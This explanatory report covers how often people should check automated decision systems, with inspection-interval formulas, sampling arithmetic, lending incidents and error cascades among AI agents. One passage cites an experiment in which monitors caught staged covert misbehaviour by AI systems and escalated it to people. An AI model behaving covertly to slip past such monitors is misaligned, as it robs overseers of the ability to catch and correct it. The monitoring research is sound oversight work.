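# How Often Humans Check Automated Decision Systems, and How Errors Spread Between Checks

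## What oversight frequency is and how an error goes unnoticed

An automated decision system is software that makes or carries out many decisions without a person approving each one. Banks use these systems to grant credit and screen payments, welfare agencies use them to assess claims, and trading firms use them to buy and sell shares. Some contain artificial intelligence, and others follow fixed rules. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, covers both kinds in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when its risks call for it. Nobody can watch every decision a busy system makes, so most monitoring happens at intervals. The review interval is the time, or the number of decisions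 or steps, between one human check and the next. Oversight frequency concerns the length of that interval and the effects a fault can have before the next check.

### A fault from start to repair

Imagine a lender whose model decides 1,000 loan applications a day. One of its inputs is the applicant's monthly income, which a payroll company supplies. On 1 March, the payroll company starts putting yearly figures in the monthly income field for employees of a few low-paying employers. About 20 applicants a day who earn $2,000 a month now appear to earn $24,000 a month. The model approves all 20, though the lender would have refused them based on their true income. The software doesn't crash, because 24,000 is a valid number.

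The fault starts on 1 March, day 0, as a latent fault, which is an error in logic, code or data that nobody has noticed. The first visible sign reaches the lender around day 35, when the earliest of these borrowers miss their first instalment. Machine-learning engineers call the known right answer to a past decision its label, and the wait for it the label delay. Five weeks is a short delay for lending, since it takes a year to find out whether a borrower repays a one-year loan.

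This lender has an early-warning method, which is a measurement with an alarm threshold, meant to prompt human review before harm is large. Every week a program counts missed first instalments, and on day 56 the count crosses the threshold. The analyst who receives the alarm has seen many false alarms (alarms raised when nothing relevant has changed) and blames the season. On day 63 she opens some files, finds a warehouse worker listed as earning $24,000 a month, and recognises the fault. The detection delay, the time from the start of the fault until someone recognises it, is 63 days. Engineers take another three days to switch off automatic approval, on day 66.

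To repair past decisions, staff must still search 66,000 applications for about 1,320 loans that should not have been approved, each belonging to a customer who may not be able to repay. Real repairs can take months. After a 2022 coding error involving 46,400 disputed debts on credit files, the US credit bureau Equifax took seven months to remove the duplicate entries and found 10,000 more in the process, National Mortgage News reported.

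### Four things people call frequency

There are four ways to describe how often the lender checks its model. Its credit committee reviews the model once a month, so the review interval is one month. At each review, staff read 50 files out of roughly 30,000, so the coverage is about 0.17% of decisions. The files come from the month just ended, so some decisions are a month old when a person first looks at them. The lender also takes an automatic measurement every week, when a program counts missed instalments.

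Improving one of these may not improve the others. If the lender ran its instalment count every hour instead of every week, it would catch an error at most a few days sooner, because the information in the count is already five weeks old. If nobody opens an hourly dashboard before the monthly meeting, the review interval is still a month. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a paper on risk decisions whose outcomes arrive late, adds that a monitoring system built on a single detection method will have unknown blind spots.

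The EDPS points out that when reviewers check only a sample of cases, people outside the sample may suffer errors that no one sees. It adds that sampling after the fact finds harm only once it has happened. It recommends sampling more heavily where the stakes are high or the system's confidence is low.

The four answers also don't show whether a check works. That depends on the sensitivity of the review, which is the probability that a check finds a fault that is present. If 2% of decisions are wrong, the chance that the monthly sample of 50 random files contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If a tired reviewer notices the odd income only half the time, each file has a 1% chance of exposing the fault, and the sensitivity of the whole review falls to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. The lender's first monthly review would then miss a fault that had been there all month about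 60% of the time.

An organisation can measure sensitivity by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers catch. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends this, along with a cruder test of whether operators ever override the machine. By that test, an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. Airport security already plants errors routinely. Software inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they missed one.

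### Kinds of review

A person can approve each decision before it takes effect. For the invented lender, this would probably expose the fault on day 0, because $24,000 a month is implausibly high for a warehouse worker. At five minutes per application, this would take ten or eleven people working full time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this arrangement "in the loop" and distinguishes it from "on the loop", where a person watches for exceptions, and "over the loop", where a person sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. It considers approval of every action impossible for AI agents because of how they are built, as programs that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves.

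Agents can have checkpoints, which are points in a multi-step task where the system waits for a person to confirm the work so far. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes software that pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. *Agent-Native Applications* also warns that review gets worse when requests come too often or under time pressure, so adding checkpoints can lower the sensitivity of each one.

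Periodic review happens on a fixed schedule, like the lender's monthly committee. It suits problems that show only in aggregate. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the radiologist who corrects one faulty report from the system designer who looks for a decline over many cases, and they note that longer-term oversight often uses data from days or weeks. If a problem arises between scheduled reviews, periodic review cannot address it until the next one.

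In continuous automatic monitoring with human escalation, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes it, automatic monitors inspect every action and people judge only the cases the monitors select. It cites a 2025 experiment in which this targeted escalation caught about 15% more true cases than blanket human oversight when both had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100. The experiment used staged covert misbehaviour by AI systems, which differs from ordinary software review and even more from lending. For the lender, a simple monitor of average recorded income would have been useful. If the other applicants earn $4,000 a month on average, the misread field raises the average recorded income from $3,960 to $4,400 on the first day.

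Event-triggered review starts after a change, such as a software release or a new data supplier. The payroll company's switch to yearly figures could have triggered a review, but only if the company had told the lender. Banks apply the same idea to validation, in which people able to challenge the developers assess whether a model works as intended. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), validation generally comes before a model's first use, and the timing of later validation depends partly on how often and how extensively the bank changes the model. Validation is meant to contain model risk, the potential for loss from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. The Federal Reserve notes that even an accurate model can carry high model risk if people use it for the wrong purpose.

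### How faults begin

The misread income field is an abrupt break. The system works one day and fails the next, and the records show a sudden change on that date. A real case occurred at Equifax, where the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2025) found that a coding error had led the company to send inaccurate credit scores to lenders. The CFPB traced the error to "test code" that Equifax had introduced on a live scoring server, which the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) dates to March 2022. More than 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low.

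Gradual drift does not happen on a single date. Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the relation between data and outcomes, that makes a model less accurate. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines it as a change in p(X, y), the joint probability distribution of the inputs X and the outcome y, between a starting point and an end point. The distance between those points is the drift's width, which is zero for abrupt drift and positive for gradual drift. If more self-employed people begin to apply for loans, p(X) changes, and monitoring can detect this from the applications alone. If people with the same income and history begin to default more often, the change is in p(y|X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. This change is more damaging, and detecting it typically requires labels, which are subject to delay. *When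 to Retrain* (2026) describes it as common for firms to leave a model frozen between retrainings, and the mismatch between the model and current conditions can grow throughout that time.

Logic can also be wrong from the first day. In July 2011 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced an automated system for assessing personal overdraft applications. According to *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million* (2016), from the Australian financial regulator ASIC, a programming error made the system ignore some applicants' declared housing and living expenses. It put their housing costs at $0 and used a benchmark for living costs that was sometimes far too low. Until September 2015 the bank approved 9,577 people it would otherwise have declined and gave another 1,152 too high a limit. Some of them had declared expenses greater than their income. The Australian broadcaster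 SBS reported that the error began when the system was introduced, so there was no error-free period to compare later results with.

Comparing a system with its past behaviour cannot reveal a fault that was present from the start. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) defines drift as a difference between the distributions that generate the data at two moments. If the calculator wrongly approves 2% of applicants in both its first month and its fortieth, the difference is zero, and an alarm set to detect differences will not go off, however sensitive it is, because the fault is part of the baseline. An abrupt break can also become part of the baseline. When a monitor compares each month with the one before, the change shows up once, and after that the faulty data are the standard.

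A reviewer therefore needs a reference from outside the system. The reviewer could compare the applicant's own form with the figure the calculator used, recalculate by hand, or apply a fixed rule that a tenant's rent cannot be zero. Records from before July 2011 could in principle have served as a reference too. But the bank's overdraft customers rose from 120,000 in 2011 to 550,000 three years later, according to The New Daily's *Royal Commission* (2018), so a reviewer could easily have mistaken some extra approvals for business success.

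Bank staff sampled lending decisions to check their validity, but the samples did not reveal the problem, which came to light when a new manager reviewed overdraft operations. Checking too few files probably does not fully explain the failure, because the fault affected 1.8% of overdraft customers, and even 100 random files a month would have included about 90 affected ones over four years. More likely, the reviewers checked whether each decision followed from the calculator's figures, and it did. The evidence was available from the first application, but the bank took more than four years to recognise the fault. It then fixed the code in 17 days according to Mandurah Mail, or 18 according to The New Daily. Compensation continued into the following year, and in its statement on the 2016 fines, Commonwealth Bank (2016) said it had "nearly completed" compensating customers.

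### Counting the exposure

Exposure is the harm or loss that builds up from the start of a fault until someone stops or corrects the system. (The Federal Reserve uses "model exposure" for something else, the weight a model's output carries in a bank's business decisions.) In the simplest case it is a product of four numbers:

exposure = decisions per day × share wrong × harm per wrong decision × days until stopped

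Suppose each wrong approval by the invented lender does $500 of harm. The harm is then 1,000 × 0.02 × $500 = $10,000 a day, or $660,000 over 66 days. The table compares the same fault under different checks, allowing three days in each case between recognizing the fault and stopping it.

| What exposes the fault | Days until stopped | Wrong approvals | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily check of average income, recognised on day 1 | 4 | 80 | $40,000 |
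| Monthly file review that finds it on day 30 | 33 | 660 | $330,000 |
| Monthly file review that misses it once | 63 | 1,260 | $630,000 |
| Weekly count of missed instalments | 66 | 1,320 | $660,000 |

Missing one review costs almost as much as doing no reviews and waiting for the borrowers to default. The best interval between reviews depends on how much a missed one costs, as well as on the cost of doing each one.

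The same formula applies to the Commonwealth Bank's figures. Its 10,729 wrong decisions over some 50 months average about seven a day, and the A$2.5 million it wrote off averages roughly A$233 per decision. At those rates, a check that stopped the error after 30 days would have left about 210 affected customers and a write-off of about A$49,000. These estimates are rough because the daily number was probably lower in 2011, when the business was smaller, and the write-off doesn't measure any hardship customers went through before receiving it. The formula also treats every day as equally harmful, which works well enough for separate loans but not where one wrong decision leads to the next and the damage accelerates.

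Several kinds of evidence bear on how often to check, and each has limits. Mathematical models can show exactly how the checking interval, sensitivity and cost trade off, but their assumptions may not hold in any actual office. In laboratory experiments, researchers plant the fault themselves, so they know when it began and can time how long people take to notice it, though usually in short sessions with little at stake. Field studies follow deployed models and can show how fast accuracy declines in use, but the researchers seldom control who checked what, or when. Incident reports give actual dates and losses, but only for errors that somebody eventually found.

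## Mathematical models of how often to inspect

The simplest models of inspection treat a fault as something that starts at a random moment and stays until a check finds it. Engineers developed these models for production lines, valves and warning systems. The same arithmetic works for an automated decision system if its owner can estimate how often faults start, how likely each review is to catch a fault, how much a check costs, and how much a day of undetected error costs.

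### The average delay

Suppose that staff check a system every T days and never miss a fault that is present, and that a fault is equally likely to start at any time between checks. The delay before staff detect it then ranges from almost zero to almost T days, with a mean of T/2. For the invented lender's monthly review, the mean delay would be 15 days.

Real checks miss things. If each check finds the fault with probability q, independently of the checks before it, it takes 1/q checks on average to find it, just as it takes two coin tosses on average to get a head. The wait for the first check still averages T/2, and each further check adds a whole interval:

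mean delay = T/2 + T(1/q − 1) = T(1/q − 1/2)

If each check misses half the faults (q = 0.5), the mean delay is 1.5T. This is three times the delay with perfect checks, because a fault waits half an interval on average for its first check and another full interval after each miss. The lender's tired reviewers, whose monthly sample had a sensitivity of about 40%, would take about 61 days on average to detect a fault, and about 13% of faults would go undetected through four monthly reviews in a row.

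The formula is slightly too optimistic for a review that samples old files. If a fault begins halfway through the month, half of the month's files predate it. At the first review, even a reviewer who recognises every error then has about a 40% chance of finding one in the lender's 50 files, down from 64%.

### Scheduled and random checks

Staff could instead check at random, with the same chance of a check every day and an average of T days between checks. Even if every check were perfect, a fault would then go unnoticed for T days on average, twice as long as on a fixed schedule. Random timing produces some short gaps and some long ones, and a fault is more likely to start in a long gap because long gaps cover more days. With imperfect checks, the mean delay is T/q, which is T/2 longer than on a fixed schedule for any value of q.

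Checking on one randomly chosen day in each period is also unpredictable, but with less delay. The mean delay is 7T/12, or 17.5 days for a monthly check. But once the check has happened, the timing is predictable for the rest of the month. If the check falls on the 3rd, everyone knows there won't be another until the next month begins.

For most software faults, unpredictable inspections have no benefit to offset the longer delay. The payroll company in the lender's example would have switched to yearly figures whatever day the credit committee met. Surprise is useful when people can respond to the schedule. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) modelled a regulator who pays to inspect a firm's quality and a firm that benefits from a reputation for quality. They found that reviews at fixed intervals are best when the regulator mainly wants information.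 When the regulator mainly wants the firm to keep making an effort, the best policy is random inspection with a constant hazard rate, meaning that an inspection is equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was. To put their policy into practice, they suggested in a 2018 draft that the regulator could keep one list of recently inspected firms and another of the rest, and pick firms at random from the second list.

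The best timing for inspections also depends on the kind of work. Ball and Knoepfle's *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* models an employee who can shirk unseen and an employer who dismisses anyone caught shirking. In this model, predictable inspections are best if the work mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best if it mainly prevents breakdowns. Maintaining a credit model mostly prevents breakdowns, so the result favours random inspections of the people who maintain it.

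Inspectors usually arrive at US nursing homes unannounced, but the gaps between visits follow a pattern, so homes can guess the date of the next one. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that homes reduced their effort after an inspection and increased it as the next one approached, and that patient survival rose and fell with that effort.

An organisation can use both kinds of timing, with a fixed schedule for reviewing a model's decisions and unannounced audits of whether staff do those reviews properly. Choosing between them is harder for payment screening, because fraudsters have a reason to learn the review schedule. Random timing also helps catch faults that follow the calendar. If an error affects only decisions made on the last day of each month, someone who inspects the live system on the 15th of every month will never see it.

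### The cheapest interval

Frequent checks cost money, and infrequent ones let losses build up. Let c be the cost of one check, λ the average number of new faults per day, and L the loss for each day that a fault goes undetected. Checking every T days costs c/T per day. Faults cost λL per day multiplied by the mean delay, so the total is:

cost per day = c/T + λLT(1/q − 1/2)

As T grows, the cost of checking falls and the loss from faults rises. The total is lowest where they are equal, which happens at:

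T* = √(c / (λL(1/q − 1/2)))

Suppose a system develops two new faults a year, each fault costs $10,000 for every day it goes undetected, and each check costs $2,000. The cheapest interval between checks is about 8.5 days if the checks are perfect and about 4.9 days if each check has a 50% chance of finding a fault that is present.

| Sensitivity of each check | Cheapest interval | Mean delay at that interval | Yearly cost of checks and faults |
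|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.5 days | 4.3 days | $171,000 |
| 0.8 | 7.0 days | 5.2 days | $209,000 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 days | 7.4 days | $296,000 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 days | 12.8 days | $513,000 |

Extra checks make up for only part of the lost sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 0.2, staff check three times as often as they would with perfect checks, but faults still last three times as long. At the cheapest interval, the total cost depends on the price c and sensitivity q of a check only through c(1/q − 1/2), so a perfect check is worth up to three times the price of one that finds half the faults. In this example, a perfect $6,000 review every 15 days would cost the same overall as a $2,000 review with a sensitivity of 0.5 every five days.

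Checking half as often or twice as often as the formula recommends raises the total cost by only 25%, so the interval doesn't need to be exact. This helps because nobody knows the fault rate precisely. An organisation that assumed two faults a year when there were really eight would check half as often as it should and pay 25% more than the minimum. Larger errors are more expensive. With two faults a year and a sensitivity of 0.5, monthly checks would bring the total cost to about $924,000 a year, roughly three times the minimum of $296,000.

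*Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) solves a closely related problem in which the system is certain to be working at the start. In one example, the failure rate is 0.02 per unit of time, a check costs 10, each unit of undetected failure costs 4, and checks miss 10% of failures. Under the best plan, the first check comes after 15.1 units and later checks follow at intervals of 13.4. The formula above gives a constant interval of 14.3. The first interval in the plan is longer because each later one begins after an imperfect check, which leaves some doubt about whether the system is still working.

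Someone may also discover a fault without any check, because its effects become obvious. *Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* extends the usual model to a system that shows symptoms some time after it fails, so staff can find the failure through either a check or the symptoms. The lender's fault came to light through missed instalments after 63 days. If symptoms always take s days to appear and perfect checks happen every T days, where T is greater than s, the mean delay before discovery is s − s²/(2T). A perfect annual review would therefore cut the lender's average delay only from 63 days to about 58, because borrowers would usually miss instalments before the review took place. A perfect monthly review would cut it to 15.

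If losses accelerate, long delays cost more than these formulas allow for, and the best interval is shorter.

### How sampling sets the sensitivity

When reviewers read only a sample of decisions, the sample size limits q. If they read 100 random decisions a week and 0.5% of all decisions are wrong, the sample contains at least one error in about 39% of weeks (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). The mean delay is then about 14 days if reviewers recognise every error they read and about 28 days if they recognise half.

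If 0.5% of decisions are wrong, reviewers would need to read about 600 a week to have a 95% chance of coming across at least one error that week. If 0.1% were wrong, they would need to read about 3,000. These numbers barely depend on how many decisions the system makes, as long as the sample is a small part of them. A company that grows tenfold and keeps reading 100 decisions a week will find errors just as quickly as before, but ten times as many people will receive wrong decisions in the meantime.

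For small samples, the mean delay depends mostly on how many files are read per month, and the interval between reviews has little effect of its own. Splitting a weekly review of 100 files into daily reviews of about 14 takes the same effort and leaves the mean delay at about 14 days, if the files are recent. Reading 400 files every four weeks gives a mean delay of about 18 days.

Targeted sampling can find an error in fewer files than random sampling, but only if the reviewer has some idea of which decisions are likely to be wrong. If 0.5% of all decisions are wrong and all the errors fall in a group that makes up 5% of decisions, then 10% of that group's decisions are wrong, and reading 29 files from the group gives a 95% chance of finding an error. A reviewer who doesn't know which group it is might divide the decisions into 20 equal groups and read 29 files from each, for a total of 580,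 about as many as a plain random sample would need.

A reviewer can also find an error without recognising that the system has a fault. Most large systems make occasional mistakes for ordinary reasons, so the reviewer may correct a single bad file and move on. How many bad files should raise an alarm is a separate statistical question.

### Faults that a check cannot see

The formula T(1/q − 1/2) assumes that each check has an independent chance of finding the fault. This is reasonable when checks miss the fault because of an unlucky sample or a moment's inattention. It is wrong when the method of checking cannot detect the fault, as was probably true of Commonwealth Bank's sampling of overdraft decisions.

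Two weekly checks with the same sensitivity of 50% can have very different mean delays before a fault is found. Suppose that a full audit once a year finds everything. If every fault has an independent 50% chance of discovery each week, the mean delay is about 10.5 days. If the weekly check instead always finds half of the possible faults and never finds the other half, the visible faults last 3.5 days on average and the invisible ones last half a year, so the mean delay across all faults is about 93 days.

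The two situations also call for opposite changes to the schedule. With the costs used earlier, independent misses shorten the cheapest interval between checks from 8.5 days to 4.9. If half of the faults are invisible to the check, repeating it more often won't find them, and the cheapest interval lengthens to about 12 days. The money saved would be better spent on a different kind of check.

Most reviews probably fall in between, with some faults easy to see and others hard. If a check finds half of the possible faults with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, its average sensitivity is again 50%, but the mean delay is about 5.1 intervals instead of 1.5. An organisation that plants errors to test its reviewers can tell which case applies by planting the missed errors again. If a second reviewer using the same method finds about half of them, the misses are close to independent,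 but if the second reviewer finds none, the problem is the method.

Safety engineers have a formula for this problem. A shutdown valve on a pipeline normally stays open and has to close in an emergency, so it can be stuck for years without anyone knowing. A proof test is a periodic test for hidden faults of this sort. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, and *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), takes this simplified equation from the European edition:

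average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT/2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous hidden faults and T is the time between proof tests. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, explain that the factor of a half arises because a fault occurs, on average, midway between two tests, as with the mean delay above. Multiplying the fault rate by the average time a fault stays hidden gives the share of time the device is out of action, which is also the chance that it will fail when needed.

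When a test can reveal only some faults, Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Imperfect Proof-Testing*, split the formula in two:

average probability of failure on demand ≈ CλT/2 + (1 − C)λT′/2

C is the coverage of the test, the share of faults it can reveal, and T′ is the time between complete overhauls, which reveal the rest. HSE's example is a valve with 0.016 dangerous faults a year on a plant that shuts down for a full test every four years. Its average probability of failure is 0.032. Operators can also move the valve partway every three months without stopping the plant, which reveals a jammed valve or a failed solenoid (the electrical part that triggers it) but not a valve that fails to close completely. These partial tests reduce the probability to about 0.015. HSE calculates that even hourly partial tests would not reduce it below 0.014, because the faults they miss can go undetected for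 up to four years, until the next full test.

The gap between good and poor tests also widens as a component ages. Green and Bell compare annual tests with different coverage over ten years. With 100% coverage, the component's average probability of failure stays constant. With 90% coverage it nearly doubles by the tenth year, and with 50% coverage it rises to five and a half times its starting value.

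Rausand and Lundteigen point out that coverage can mean either a fixed fraction of all faults or the probability that a test detects a fault when one is present. This probability may vary from test to test. They set the distinction aside in their calculations, but in reviews of decision systems, the meaning that applies determines whether checking more often will help.

HSE limits its equations to devices that face a real demand no more than once a year. A lending model that makes 1,000 decisions a day far exceeds that limit, but the safeguards around it may not. Suppose the program that counts missed instalments fails silently once every ten years on average. If someone tests it once a year with a planted example, the chance that it won't be working when a fault occurs is about 5%. With a monthly test, the chance is about 0.4%. The same calculation applies to a rarely used off switch.

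Safety engineers, unlike economists, choose the interval by working backwards from the highest probability of failure they will accept. According to Risknowlogy's *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, the related standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, requires companies to set the test frequency this way. In one of Green and Bell's examples, a system tested yearly has a 0.7% probability of failure, which puts it in the second-lowest of four safety levels. Testing every two years doubles the probability to 1.4% and drops the system to the lowest level. This method doesn't require putting a price on each day of failure, so it may suit harms such as wrongly stopped welfare payments better than a cost formula does.

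### Where the models came from

Duncan's *The Economic Design of X-bar Charts used to Maintain Current Control* (1956) used costs to design factory control charts. A worker measures a few items from the production line at regular intervals and plots their average, and an average outside the chart's limits suggests that the process has shifted. Duncan chose the sample size, interval and limits together by weighing the cost of sampling and false alarms against the cost of running a shifted process. *Determining the Most Appropriate Sampling Interval for a Shewhart X-chart* (1986), a thesis at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, used his model to change the interval when the rate of disturbances changes. The formula for T* can be used in the same way. T* is inversely proportional to the square root of the fault rate, so if a major software update makes faults four times as likely for a while, the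 interval should halve for that period.

Duncan's model assumes that a factory starts each run in good order and produces indefinitely. Neither assumption holds for the Commonwealth Bank calculator, which was wrong from its first day. *A general model for the optimal economic design of X̄ charts* (Del Castillo and Montgomery, 1996) extended Duncan's model to production runs of limited length and included the effect of setting up each run. Software is often closer to this version because a new release may replace the old one every few weeks. If the new release removes a fault, a check the day before can prevent only one day of losses. A factory worker can also measure a bolt immediately, whereas the lender may wait a year to learn whether a loan was good.

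Work on inspection schedules for equipment followed in the early 1960s. *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure* (Munford, 1976) traces the standard cost model to Barlow and Hunter in 1960. Their model assigns a fixed cost to each inspection and another to each unit of time that a failure goes unnoticed. Munford thinks this suits early-warning systems, because a country is vulnerable for as long as its warning system is down. In 1963 Barlow, Hunter and Proschan looked for the schedule with the lowest expected cost when the probability distribution of the failure time is known.

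For equipment that wears out, the gaps in that schedule shrink with age. In Kaio and Osaki's example, the average life is 200 units of time, the first check comes after 123 units, and the next gaps are 77, 70 and 67. The exact schedule is awkward to compute, but they found that schedules from three simpler methods cost less than half a percent more. One of these methods builds on Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, which replaces separate checks with a smooth rate of checks per day. In Kaio and Osaki's version, the best rate rises with the square root of the current failure rate. When the failure rate is constant, their rule gives the same interval as the formula for T* with perfect checks.

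Software doesn't wear out, but its fault rate tends to jump when someone changes the code, the data supplier or the rules, and then to fall as users and engineers find the new errors. A schedule that makes checks more frequent as the system ages would therefore put most of them at the wrong times. Under the square-root rule, if a release raises the fault rate ninefold, checks should be three times as frequent until the rate comes down.

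Munford lists the assumptions behind these models, and several are doubtful for software. One is that inspections do no harm, but the error in Equifax's credit scores came from test code on a live server. Another is that every inspection reveals the true state of the system. A third is that a failed system stays failed until someone repairs it, but a data supplier may correct its feed without telling its customers. The system would then pass every check, while thousands of earlier wrong decisions remained in it.

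For a new model, the hardest assumption to meet is that its owner knows how likely failure is. Past fault counts are a poor guide because they omit faults that nobody found. An organisation whose reviewers miss many faults will record few, estimate a low λ and conclude that it can check less often. In 1961 Derman proposed a schedule that doesn't require the failure rate, but does require the system's maximum life. It minimises the expected cost under the worst possible distribution of failures. With perfect checks, each gap is shorter than the last by c/L, so that a late failure, which comes after more inspections, costs no more in total than an early one. For the $2,000 check and $10,000 daily loss, and a system due for retirement after a year, this takes about 60 checks, with gaps that shrink from about 12 days to less than a day. The perfect-check formula, which uses the fault rate, needs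 about 43 checks a year, so not knowing the rate adds only about 17.

### Sheridan's supervisor

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave a procedure in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) for deciding how long the supervisor of a process should wait between readings. The supervisor adjusts the controls after each reading, using the best information available, and tries to maximise a payoff. The procedure applies even if nothing fails. Sheridan based it on preposterior analysis, which means calculating, before taking a reading, how much it is likely to improve the decision that follows.

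Readings go out of date because the process keeps changing while the controls stay where the last reading put them. In a simple version of the model, the ideal setting drifts at random, and the expected squared error t days after a reading is σ²t. If each unit of squared error costs k per day, the average daily loss over an interval of T days is kσ²T/2. If each reading costs c, readings add c/T per day, and the best interval is √(2c/(kσ²)), again a square root. A lender whose customers' circumstances change slowly is in much the same position as this supervisor, so this model suits the lender better than one built around a sudden failure.

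The model works less well when readings arrive late. Repayment data that are d days old add kσ²d to the average daily loss, whatever the value of T. Only a faster source of information, such as a check on the applications themselves, can remove this loss. Sheridan's supervisor can reset the controls at every reading, but a bank may need months to retrain and approve a credit model. If nobody can act on a reading until the next model release, extra readings before then are of little use except when they give a reason to stop the system.

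People don't necessarily follow the best schedule even when the model fits. In an experiment by Sheridan and Rouse, people had to predict the output of a randomly disturbed filter. They tended to avoid long prediction intervals even when long ones were optimal.

### Checks between steps

*The Critical Horizon* (2026) analyses where to inspect long production processes and chains of AI reasoning to find which step caused a bad result. Evidence of an early mistake fades as later steps build on it, so someone who sees only the final output may need a very large number of examples to trace the cause. An inspection partway through reduces the number of steps over which the evidence can fade.

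If evidence fades at the same rate at every step, the worst case depends only on the longest distance from any step to the next inspection, so even spacing is best. If some steps destroy more evidence than others, *The Critical Horizon* spaces inspections by the amount of information lost. A step that condenses 50 pages into one paragraph could need an inspection right after it, while ten steps that only copy figures between tables might share one.

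## Models of how an error grows between checks

The square-root formula for the best review interval assumes that a fault causes the same loss every day until someone finds it. Many faults cause a larger loss each day, because wrong decisions go on causing harm or lead to new errors. The faster the daily loss grows, the more an organisation gains from shortening a long interval.

### Linear, quadratic and exponential growth

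Loss grows linearly with time when each wrong decision causes harm only once. The invented lender's misread income field cost $10,000 a day whether the fault was two days old or sixty. If a fault costs L per day and perfect checks happen every T days, the mean loss per fault is LT/2, so halving the interval between checks halves the mean loss.

Loss grows quadratically when wrong records accumulate at a steady rate and each keeps causing harm. Suppose a coding error at a credit bureau adds a false debt to 20 people's files every day, and each false debt costs its victim $10 a day in higher interest. By day 30, 600 files are wrong and the harm has reached $6,000 a day. If the daily harm rises by a each day ($200 here), the total loss after t days is at²/2, which is $90,000 after 30 days and $360,000 after 60.

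With perfect checks, the delay is equally likely to be anything from 0 to T, and the mean of t² over that range is T²/3. The mean loss per fault is therefore aT²/6, which is $30,000 with checks every 30 days and $7,500 with checks every 15. Halving the interval quarters the loss. If each check costs c and λ new faults start per day, the total is:

cost per day = c/T + λaT²/6

The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λaT/3, equals zero. This gives T³ = 3c/(λa), so the best interval is:

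T* = (3c/(λa))^(1/3)

For the credit bureau, with two faults a year and $2,000 checks, T* is about 17.6 days. At that interval, the bureau spends twice as much on checks as it loses to faults, whereas the two amounts are equal when loss grows linearly. Checking too rarely is worse than checking too often, because doubling the interval raises the total cost by 67%, while halving it raises the total by 42%.

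Weak checks also increase the loss more here than under linear growth. If each check misses half the faults, the mean loss per fault is 13 times what it would be with perfect checks, rather than three times. Most of the loss comes from the few faults that several checks miss.

Loss grows exponentially when errors produce further errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models a false claim spreading like an infection among AI agents that reuse one another's output. The propagation probability, β, is the chance that an agent treats a false claim in another agent's output as a usable premise. Suppose β is 25% and each agent's output reaches four agents that don't yet hold the claim. Each holder then adds one new holder per round on average, so the number of holders doubles each round and grows from one to about 1,000 after ten rounds. The growth slows once most agents hold the claim.

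An error that produces less than one further error on average tends to die out. But *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which models errors passing along a chain of agents, notes that such errors can persist if the original prompt is ambiguous and lacks factual context.

The table compares mean losses under perfect checks, setting the loss with weekly checks at 1. In the exponential column, the number of errors doubles every week.

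| Time between checks | Linear | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 weeks | 2 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 4 weeks | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| 8 weeks | 8 | 64 | 102 |

When errors grow exponentially, the benefit of checking more often depends on the doubling time. If errors double every week, checking every four weeks instead of every eight cuts the mean loss tenfold, but checking every week instead of every two cuts it by a factor of only 2.6. Imperfect checks are dangerous when the interval is as long as the doubling time. If each check finds half the remaining faults, the number of surviving faults halves at each check, but the loss from each survivor doubles by the next one. The average loss then keeps growing until the errors can spread no further.

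### Chains of dependent steps

Errors also build up over the course of a single task. Suppose an AI agent must complete 100 steps, each depending on the one before, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance of an error-free run is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange this formula to find the longest task that a model can complete with probability s when its accuracy per step is p:

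longest task = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, the figure is about 693 steps. Checks along the way reduce repeated work. If a perfect check follows every 25 steps and the agent redoes any faulty stretch, an agent with 99% accuracy needs about 129 steps on average to finish a 100-step task. With a single check at the end, it needs about 273.

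Agents that correct their own errors are more likely to complete long runs successfully. An agent that immediately fixes half of its errors would finish about 61% of its 100-step runs without a remaining error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a model in which repairs can take longer. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of developing one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repairs, about 10% of runs avoid permanent failure for 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing an error, about 60% do.

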